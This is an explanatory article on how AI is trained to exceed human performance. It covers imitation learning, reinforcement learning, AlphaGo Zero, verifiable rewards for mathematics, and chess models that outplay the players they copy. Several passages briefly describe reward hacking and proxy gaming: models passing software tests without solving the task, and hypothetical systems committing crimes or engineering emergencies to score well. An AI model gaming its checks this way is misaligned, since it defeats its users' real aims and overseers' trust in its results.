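# Training AI to outperform people at what people care about

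## What does it mean to exceed human performance?

Machine learning produces programs that acquire a skill from examples or practice, without anyone writing out its rules by hand. On a growing list of tasks, computers now outperform every living person. Chess was an early case. Deep Blue, a program that relied largely on hand-written rules and fast search, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, puts a chess program's expected win rate against the strongest human player of all time at 98.8%. After Deep Blue, programs that learned how to play surpassed the best people at Go and at shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

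People want help with many things besides board games, such as letters, advice, research and office management. It is much less clear how to train AI to outperform people by the same margin at these tasks, partly because it is hard to define what "better than people" means.

### Four senses of "superhuman"

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), a review of how researchers test AI systems, calls "super-human performance" a vague term. It could mean better than the average person, the average expert, any human, or all of humanity together.

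A system can be superhuman in speed alone. For example, a model that answers email just as well as a competent secretary, but in seconds and in a thousand copies at once, would get through more work than any office could.

An AI can also exceed human performance by being broader than any one person. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scored at or above human level on the American bar exam, the law school admission test and the SATs, and could also write working code. This kind of breadth is easy to overrate. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* points out that a bar exam result is informative about people because those who do well tend to have the other abilities a lawyer needs. A language model may get the same result without having those abilities.

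Being better than the best expert at a given task is a stricter standard, and chess programs meet it. A stranger case is work that exceeds people's ability to judge it, so that no one can tell by looking whether the answer is right. The two differ in Go, where people may be unable to judge a move but can still see who wins. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that turned the game in its favor. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) recall in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that no human would have recommended it, and spectators could not judge it when they saw it.

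Many jobs never produce a result that anyone can read off this way. Jan Leike, the first author of that paper, later made this the centre of the problem. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) suggested that supervising an agent smarter than people is in some sense equivalent to supervising agents on hard tasks, since people want smart agents to do hard tasks.

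### Learning to play Go, learning to be an assistant

Training a system to win at Go or to be a good personal assistant produces a **policy**, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. The policy is now usually a neural network. A Go policy takes a board position and assigns a probability to every legal move. An assistant's policy takes the client's instructions, calendar and correspondence so far and assigns probabilities to what it could write or do next. These probabilities are useless before training. Training improves them using a **training signal**, which is anything that marks some outputs as better than others.

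One kind of signal is a record of somebody doing the task well. In **imitation learning**, the developer records each situation *s* that a demonstrator faced and the action *a* they took, which gives the policy π an example to copy at every step. The developer then adjusts π to raise the probability π(*a* | *s*) of those actions (in practice, the sum of log π(*a* | *s*) over the whole record). For Go, the record is a library of expert games, and for the assistant, it is the letters, bookings and reminders of a skilled human assistant.

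**Reinforcement learning** (RL) doesn't need example answers. The system acts, receives a score called the reward, and shifts towards actions that scored higher. Training thus raises the expected sum of the rewards its actions earn. In Go, the only reward may be +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing it. That score doesn't show which of a hundred or more moves deserve the credit, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. The algorithm addresses this by learning from very many games, since good moves appear more often in wins.

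Winning at Go is a **simple objective**, one that a program can evaluate exactly with little computation, but being a good personal assistant is not. Leike and colleagues observe that real-world tasks do not come with a reward function, and that the objective is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions. To apply RL anyway, a developer must choose a **proxy**, a measurable stand-in for what the user wants, such as the number of emails answered or a satisfaction rating.

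Proxies can fail mildly or badly. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a mild failure. On 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, AI agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked correctly but couldn't be added to the project as it stood, because of thin test coverage, bad formatting or poor general quality. Passing the tests was only a proxy for writing usable code. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, imagined a bad failure, in which a very capable system with the goal "maximize the amount of money in this bank account" could commit crimes to achieve it.

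### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How much a developer must rely on proxies depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts tasks by how people can evaluate them.

A **crisp task** has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Proving a mathematical result is an example. A **fuzzy task** is one where it is hard to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. Telling whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy because nobody can write down the rule, but people recognise a bus when they see one, so almost anyone can supervise the task. A **hard-to-supervise task** is one where human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. Deciding what a body of research implies is an example. Nineteenth-century physicists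 widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, and physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905.

A developer can reduce random errors by averaging the judgments of more judges, but this doesn't remove systematic errors that the judges share. Adding judges then makes the training signal more consistent without correcting the error.

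An assistant can face all of these in one working day. Finding an hour when six people are free is a crisp task. Getting the tone of a condolence letter right is fuzzy, but most readers know a good letter when they see one, and Bowkis and colleagues class writing as fuzzy and easy to supervise. Advice on whether a client should sell the family business is harder to supervise, because it can be eloquent and wrong, and the client may not find out for years, if ever.

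One estimate of how often experts agree on fuzzy work comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each with a label for the better proposal, and estimated that human researchers agree with those labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic was looking for cases where people agree, so agreement on randomly chosen proposals is probably lower. Experts can also agree and be wrong, as physicists were about the aether.

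### Broad and narrow training

Suppose a learner could become a far better personal assistant than any human if someone could specify perfectly what that means, which nobody can. The available ways of training it lie on a spectrum, which researchers have used to motivate iterated amplification. In this proposal by Paul Christiano, a person works with many copies of a model, the next model is trained on the joint result, and the process repeats. Two of the methods on the spectrum use **inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL), in which the system observes behaviour and infers the objective that the behaviour appears to pursue.

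| Method | Training signal | The personal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Broad RL | An occasional score for the eventual consequences | Once a year the client rates how well things have gone |
| Broad IRL | Human behaviour, as evidence of deep, long-term values | The system infers from years of choices what the client wants out of life, and pursues it |
| Narrow RL | A frequent score for how reasonable each choice looks | The client marks every draft and every booking |
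| Narrow IRL | Human behaviour, as evidence of near-term aims | The system infers that the client likes short meetings, and arranges them |
| Imitation learning | Records of an expert at work | The system writes what a skilled human assistant would have written |

The broad methods do not specify how to achieve a good result. Training on a yearly rating, for example, can find and reinforce any way of organising a life that earns a high rating, including ways no human assistant ever thought of. This freedom is also dangerous, because any objective that a developer can actually supply for "a good year" is a proxy, and optimisation pushes towards whatever scores highest, even where that conflicts with the client's real interests. Even a proxy that is almost right can have a disastrous optimum. Broad IRL has the same problem, because many different long-term values fit the same behaviour, and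 the system needs a theory of human psychology and irrationality to choose among them.

The narrow methods keep the system close, at each step, to what people already do or approve of. This lowers the risk of a wrong objective but doesn't remove it. For example, a system rewarded for actions that look reasonable might create emergencies in which drastic actions look reasonable. Staying close to people also limits how capable the system can become. Training a system to imitate a skilled assistant makes that assistant's level the target. Step-by-step scoring has a similar ceiling, since an expert scoring AlphaGo's moves one by one would probably have given Move 37 a low score. There is dispute about how firm these ceilings are, and they don't limit speed or scale, because a system that imitates an ordinary assistant can still run fast and in many copies.

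The methods that could produce the most new abilities also depend most on an objective that nobody knows how to write, while the safer methods stay near the human level. The challenge is to build a system that is both much better than people and aimed at what people want.

### Judging is often easier than doing

Much of the hope for an answer rests on the fact that people can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. For example, a client who could never plan a good trip through four cities can usually say which of two itineraries is better. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume in their approach that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior".

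An answer can be easier to check than to produce. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to the psychology of memory, where recognising a thing is easier than recalling it, and to the distinction in computer science between P and NP, roughly between problems that a computer can solve quickly and problems whose solutions it can check quickly. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed route takes one pass along it, while finding one may take an enormous search. In experiments for *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), language models learned to check such cycles accurately without being able to generate them.

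Where results are easier to judge than to produce, scores can teach an AI more than demonstrations can. A demonstration shows only what the demonstrator can do. The demonstrator also has to solve the credit assignment problem by knowing the right action at every step, which is why Leike and colleagues expect that training on demonstrations will not typically lead to strongly superhuman performance. Someone who scores outcomes only needs to recognise a better result, including one they could not have produced, and the algorithm has to work out how to get there. For example, a person can judge a route through a maze knowing only that it must reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to demonstrate the way from anywhere in the maze, they must know the right turn at every junction.

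Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tested a version of this on text summarisation, using the same human preferences between pairs of summaries in two ways. The first method trained the policy directly on the pairs. The second used them to train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would score an output. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the policy was trained on the best and the worst. With the same starting model, data and optimiser, the second method did better by 10 to 12 percentage points, as judged by the language model GPT-4o, even though a reward model cannot hold more information about people's preferences than the data it was trained on.

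Their explanation is that a good judge of summaries is simpler to learn than a good writer of them, and that training against a simple judge narrows the search to policies that such a judge would rate highly. If so, the advantage should vanish where judging is no simpler than doing the task. When they tried two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, the advantage shrank to about one point. This second result is the persuasive one, but it concerns preferences, not demonstrations, so it supports the claim about scores only by analogy.

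In *ReSyn* (2026), a language model wrote practice problems for another model, along with either the answers or rules for checking an answer. The second model's accuracy rose faster with the checking rules, as one would expect if rules are easier to get right than answers.

Sometimes training on demonstrations is enough, and RL adds little. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 artificial problems in diagnosing failed AI training runs, with answers graded by a program. Training their system to imitate 1,200 model solutions raised its score on the hard problems from 31.1 to 78.5 out of 100. Sixty steps of RL then added 0.22 points on familiar kinds of problem, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. RL learns by comparing attempts that turn out differently, and the system's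 remaining errors were mostly the same at every attempt. This was a short run on one synthetic benchmark, but the same limit applies wherever every attempt at a problem gets the same score.

Judging an answer also isn't always easier than producing one. To mark a bare "yes" or "no", the judge must already know the answer. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but add that judging becomes easier again once the user also asks for an explanation. *The Future of Facts* cites one study that found no gap between generating and verifying on a set of factual questions, and another in which models generated better than they verified. Hard-to-supervise tasks have a more serious problem, because the judge is consistently wrong about some answers, and a learner that optimizes for the judge's score will learn to give those answers. Go is at the other extreme, since a few lines of code can count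 the board without relying on human opinion.

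## How does reinforcement learning get past human level?

A program that can score a finished game of Go can play itself millions of times and record who won, without human supervision. The success of programs trained this way suggests, but doesn't prove, that copying people limits a system to about human level and that learning from the results of its own actions removes that limit. The strongest version of this claim is that reinforcement learning on simple objectives is the only proven way to surpass the best humans.

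David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of RL research, come close to this position in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They say that imitating people reproduces many human skills to a competent level, but has not by itself reached superhuman intelligence across many important tasks, and probably cannot. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay with Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, that the biggest advances have come from massive computation with very little built-in human knowledge. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports Sutton's view that AI needs data from experience, beyond a fixed stock of human text and images.

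AI has also passed human level without reinforcement learning. Deep Blue did so at chess with mostly hand-written rules. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that laboratories had measured, and some chess models trained only to imitate human players have outplayed the people they copied. But reinforcement learning with an exact score has the strongest record at skills that consist of long chains of decisions, where nobody can demonstrate the best ones. AlphaGo Zero is the clearest example.

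### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go without seeing any human games. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, including the one that played Move 37, first learned to imitate expert players and then improved through RL. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. Its designers gave it the rules, the shape of the board and the final score.

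The program has one neural network, which takes a position and outputs a probability *p*(*a*) for every legal move *a* and a number *v* between −1 and +1 that forecasts the result for the player whose turn it is. Early in training, both outputs are nearly useless.

Before each move, AlphaGo Zero runs a tree search rather than simply playing the move with the highest *p*. The search tries out continuations on an imaginary board 1,600 times. Each try follows the moves that have turned out well so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely visited. When a try reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds that evaluation to the record of every move that led there. Most tries end up going to the moves that got the best results in the search. The share of tries that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π(*a*).

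These are usually better than *p*. The network may give a high probability to a move that loses a group of stones five moves later, and the search can find that loss by playing those five moves out.

The program picks its moves from π, plays both sides to the end of the game, and records the result *z* as +1 or −1. For each position in the game, training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

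(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

(The full formula also has a small penalty on large network weights.) The first term pulls the forecast *v* towards the game's actual result. The second pulls *p* towards π, so the network learns to propose, without searching, the moves that took the search 1,600 tries to find. The next search then starts from a better network and finds better moves, which improve the network again. In effect this is imitation learning in which the program imitates the moves it finds when it has more time to compute. Training on the real results of the games keeps the program from merely reinforcing its own mistakes.

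After 72 hours of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games it played against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It ran on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while the older program had used 48. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

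In the paper, DeepMind also compared self-play directly with imitation by training a network of the same design on a library of expert human games. This network was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours of training and went on to play much better. The network trained on human games remained better at predicting the moves of human professionals, getting about 54% of them right against 49% for the self-taught network. The researchers suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

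To play this well, the program needed to search ahead when choosing each move, as well as use its trained network. With both, it reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. The same network without search reached 3,055, slightly below the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion in 2015. Training had still taught the network much of what the search found.

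### From Go to language models

Most of what a language model writes has no final score, but a program can score some of it, by comparing the answer to a sum with the known answer or by running code against tests. Training a model on such scores is called **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards**. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also counts proof validity and simulator scores among the usable signals. It gives the availability of such checks as one reason RL became central to "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

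The developer starts with a model already trained on a vast amount of human text and gives it a problem with a known answer. In the basic version that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, the model writes its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked box. A program compares that answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning can take any form that leads to right answers.

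A single reward of 1 says little on its own, because the problem may have been easy. The model therefore answers the same problem several times, and training compares the attempts with one another. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the formula that DeepSeek's method uses, the **group-relative advantage**. If the model makes *G* attempts, and attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

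*Â*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the *G* rewards) / (standard deviation of the *G* rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then adjusts the network to make the two correct attempts more probable and the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to their advantages.

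The same calculation for other results shows how the signal changes with the difficulty of the problem.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures both get a large push. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, the formula gives 0/0, which implementations treat as zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

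An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate how well the model will do. Yang and colleagues explain that this network is often about as large as the model, so using the group average instead saves a lot of memory and computation. Both methods also limit how far one update can move the model, by removing the incentive to change an answer's probability beyond a set ratio. DeepSeek's version adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

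Every word in a correct attempt gets the same +1.73, including any mistakes that didn't change the result. This is the credit assignment problem again, and as in Go, the solution is to use a very large number of attempts.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, applied the method used for Go to mathematical proof. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), DeepMind translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and trained the system on them with RL. While working on a hard problem, AlphaProof also creates millions of similar problems and learns from solving them. With help from a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five of 609 contestants solved.

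### What makes it work

Each attempt has to be quick and easy to check, because learning takes so many attempts. No panel of experts could have marked 4.9 million games of Go. Even a machine check can take a lot of computing power when the work is large enough. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls that his own computer ran out of memory when he tried to check Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

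The check must also stay correct when the model tries a huge number of answers. A marking scheme that wrongly passes one answer in ten thousand is good enough for a school exam, but in training the model may eventually stumble on that answer, get a reward, and produce it more often. Counting the score on a Go board has no such gaps, but programmers' tests often do, and models have learned to pass them without solving the task. Lean's check is much stronger, but it is still software. The release notes of Lean (2026) report a flaw, fixed in July, that let a malicious program trick the checker into accepting a false theorem. According to Lean, a researcher found another such flaw, fixed earlier that month, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

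Failure also has to be safe and quick. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games without doing any harm, and each game ended within minutes. But a client can sell the family business only once, so an AI advising on the sale can't learn by repeatedly getting it wrong.

Finally, the learner needs some early successes. Self-play guarantees them because every game has a winner and the opponent is always equally strong. Hard mathematical problems come with no such guarantee. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will include at least one success. If the chance is 0.01%, fewer than one group in a thousand will, and almost all the computation is wasted.

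A model usually gets its first few successes by imitating people. Wei recommends this in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, but after that he prefers to let the model learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from people's. So RL on language models starts from a model that has absorbed an enormous amount of human knowledge, rather than replacing that knowledge as AlphaGo Zero did.

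Many fuzzy tasks don't meet these conditions, including the creative writing and open-ended questions that Yang and colleagues mention. Developers can extend RL to such tasks by using written rubrics or another model to score the outputs, but those scores are proxies for quality.

### Mathematics and code by late 2026

The gains have been largest where the conditions hold best. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The set was corrected because 42% of all FrontierMath problems had errors, which shows how hard it is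 to write even an exact check.

A model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning, so mathematicians want proofs. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists in machine-checked proof call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". They also worry about calls to translate all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible, because they think doing it badly could cause lasting damage.

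Lean can accept a proof of a statement that differs from the theorem people meant to prove. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would never accept a proof of it, but a subtler mistake could produce a provable statement that still isn't Fermat's Last Theorem. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully.

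So the main results of the autumn have quite different standing.

| Result (2026) | Developer | Evidence from outside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (September) | Anthropic | Buzzard compiled the code. The theorem was already known, and the proof follows a human account from 1995 |
| Navier–Stokes problem, on the motion of fluids, in a version with an outside force (September) | OpenAI | A Cambridge-led team found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper, though the code probably does contain a solution |
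| 722 mathematics papers (October) | OpenAI | 290 came with Lean code, of which about 38 don't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI's side has retracted three other papers over a sign error |
| Kakeya conjecture; disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (October) | OpenAI | OpenAI published the output, and experts have begun to study it |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, from particle physics (October) | OpenAI | None. The 1,147-page proof is unpublished |
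| Riemann Hypothesis (November) | An Anthropic mathematician with Claude | Independent groups checked both statement and proof |

Buzzard describes the Fermat proof in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The details on Navier–Stokes and OpenAI's October claims come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the best-attested new result on this list. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean code. The proof is too long for anyone to read, so confidence in it depends on how it was checked.

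The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another.

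The check shows that the theorem is true, but not how much of the work was Claude's. Alpöge steered the research towards an approach based on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that near the end it "far outpaced me", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports. He also says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. The proof is probably best described as joint work by a strong mathematician and a model on a problem that no mathematician had solved in 167 years.

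It is harder to say how much of this is due to RL. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement didn't name the version of Claude or explain how it was trained. Better pretraining, more computation per problem and good human direction could all have contributed. The result fits the claim that RL with exact checks leads past human level, but unlike DeepMind's comparison of two Go networks, it isn't a controlled test of that claim.

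The proof came as a surprise. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof around 2050. According to Anthropic, Claude had tried and failed to settle the hypothesis three months before the proof, but the attempt led to a smaller new result on the same function.

Evidence about code is weaker, because most software has tests but no proof of correctness. METR estimates the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length was about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR's tasks were not long enough to measure the later figure reliably. This is rapid progress, but it doesn't show that a model writes better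 software than the best programmers. Tests can also be wrong. OpenAI (February 2026) audited 138 problems that models often failed in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

People disagree about how far AI's success in mathematics will extend to other tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible, because there is no definite test for a good wedding plan.

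Even in mathematics, the test covers only part of what people want. Tao argued in an October lecture at Caltech that solving problems is a means to broader ends, and that further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms the subject (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*). Lean can confirm that a 17-million-line proof is valid, but it can't check whether the proof helps anyone understand prime numbers.

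### Does RL create new abilities?

When RL raises a model's score, it may have taught the model something new, or it may have made the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The formula for the advantage gives some reason to suspect the second, because training changes the probabilities of answers the model produced and never shows it an answer from elsewhere.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL by **pass@k**, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts.

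Suppose, for example, that the original model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and that RL changes these figures to 90% and 0%. The average score on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%, which makes the model more useful. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both (for B, the chance is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%), while the trained model solves only A.

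According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), several later studies also suggest that RL mainly makes a model produce solutions it could already find, with some loss of variety.

The main reply is that these training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematical benchmarks, where the original was already good, the trained model's success over many attempts was no higher or even lower, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

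*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. It argues that RL makes the model better at small steps it can already do, which lets it combine them into long solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will get all twenty right about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem 36% of the time, which is a new ability for practical purposes even though it could already do each step.

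Go is a starker example of the same point. A player choosing moves at random could in principle produce one of AlphaGo Zero's games, since every legal move has some probability, but it would be odd to conclude that AlphaGo Zero learned nothing new. Saying "the model could already do it" is meaningful only relative to a realistic number of attempts, and studies that allow different numbers of attempts can reach different conclusions.

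*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) looks for the effect of RL within individual solutions. It tests rival explanations by intervening on a base model as it works through hard competition problems, and its subtitle attributes the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make". That would fit both the modest changes sceptics observe and the large improvements in results, since one good decision early in a proof can determine the rest. But the paper studies only one trained model. Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from fairly small open models, because the comparison requires the model from before RL, which the companies with the strongest systems rarely release.

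## Can imitation alone outperform the people imitated?

A model that learns only by copying people has no obvious way to outperform them, and developers seldom expect it to. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes surpassing the expert as outside the field's usual focus and lists other benefits of imitation, such as efficient training and small, fast models. If imitation could never exceed the expert's level, it would be hard to dispute the claim that reinforcement learning is the only proven way to surpass human performance.

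Maia, a family of chess programs that learned only to predict the moves of human players at a given level, can outplay the people it imitates. Zhang and Malach (2024) report in *Transcendence*, a post about their research, that the version trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at about 1500. Lichess, the free chess site that hosts Maia, explains in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that playing this version is more like facing a committee of 1100-rated players than facing one of them.

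### Sampling and voting

The research paper behind that post, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gives the effect a name and a definition. The training data come from *k* "experts", which here means anyone who contributed, however weak. Let *R*(*f*) be the average reward that a player or model *f* earns over the test situations. A model *f̂* shows **transcendence** if it does better than the best of its sources:

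*R*(*f̂*) > max *R*(*f*ᵢ)

In the paper's setting, faithful copying can never achieve this. Training pushes the model to match the probabilities in its data. If all the experts contribute equally, a perfectly trained model ends up with their average:

*f̂*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*)

Sampling from this average is equivalent to picking an expert at random and letting them answer. The expected reward is the mean of the experts' rewards, so it can't exceed the best expert's. This limit holds even with unlimited data and a perfect learner, so more data or a bigger network wouldn't help.

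Changing how the model turns its probabilities into a choice does help. Developers control this with a setting called the **temperature**, τ. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As τ approaches 0, the model almost always picks its most probable option.

Suppose that in some chess position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random among ten worse moves, so that each of those gets 6%. A model that has learned these probabilities will play the best move this often:

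| Temperature | Chance of playing the best move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% |
| Close to 0 | 100% |

At a temperature of 1, the model plays as well as the players it imitates. Lowering the temperature to near 0 makes it choose the most common move, which is the best one. Zhang and colleagues prove that low-temperature sampling amounts to a majority vote among the experts.

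In this example a single player could get the same benefit by always making their own most frequent choice. But a group can also find the best move when none of its members choose it most often. Zhang and Malach illustrate this with two players who have opposite weaknesses. Both play the best move 40% of the time, but the first blunders on the left side of the board the other 60% of the time, while the second blunders on the right. Their average is 30% left, 40% best and 30% right, so the best move wins the vote.

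### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training three small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on human games from Lichess. Each had 50 million parameters and was trained only on games between players rated up to a cap. The caps were 1000, 1300 and 1500, and the average player is rated roughly 1500.

The models received each game as a line of text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. Their training included no board, rules, player ratings or reward for good moves. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. It lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five tries.

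At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper in one place gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither surpassed the players in its data, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 didn't surpass the players in its data at any temperature.

The improvement came mostly from a few moments in each game. The researchers used Stockfish to compare the weakest model's moves at low temperature with the ones it would have sampled at a temperature of 1. On average, the low-temperature moves raised its chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points, but in some positions the gain was over 5 points. This makes sense because weak players can play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. Most of their peers would have avoided that blunder, so the model avoids it at low temperature.

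Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data were less diverse. They measured how much players' choices varied in positions that came up often, and found less variation as the rating cap rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that random slips don't explain the difference between 1500 and 2000. If 1500-rated players all overlook the same things, voting won't correct the resulting mistakes.

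This explanation is plausible but not well tested. The evidence comes from three models, and the researchers could measure variety only in common positions, which leaves out most of the middle game. None of the models reached a rating much above 1500, so perhaps that is as well as such a small network can play without being shown the board.

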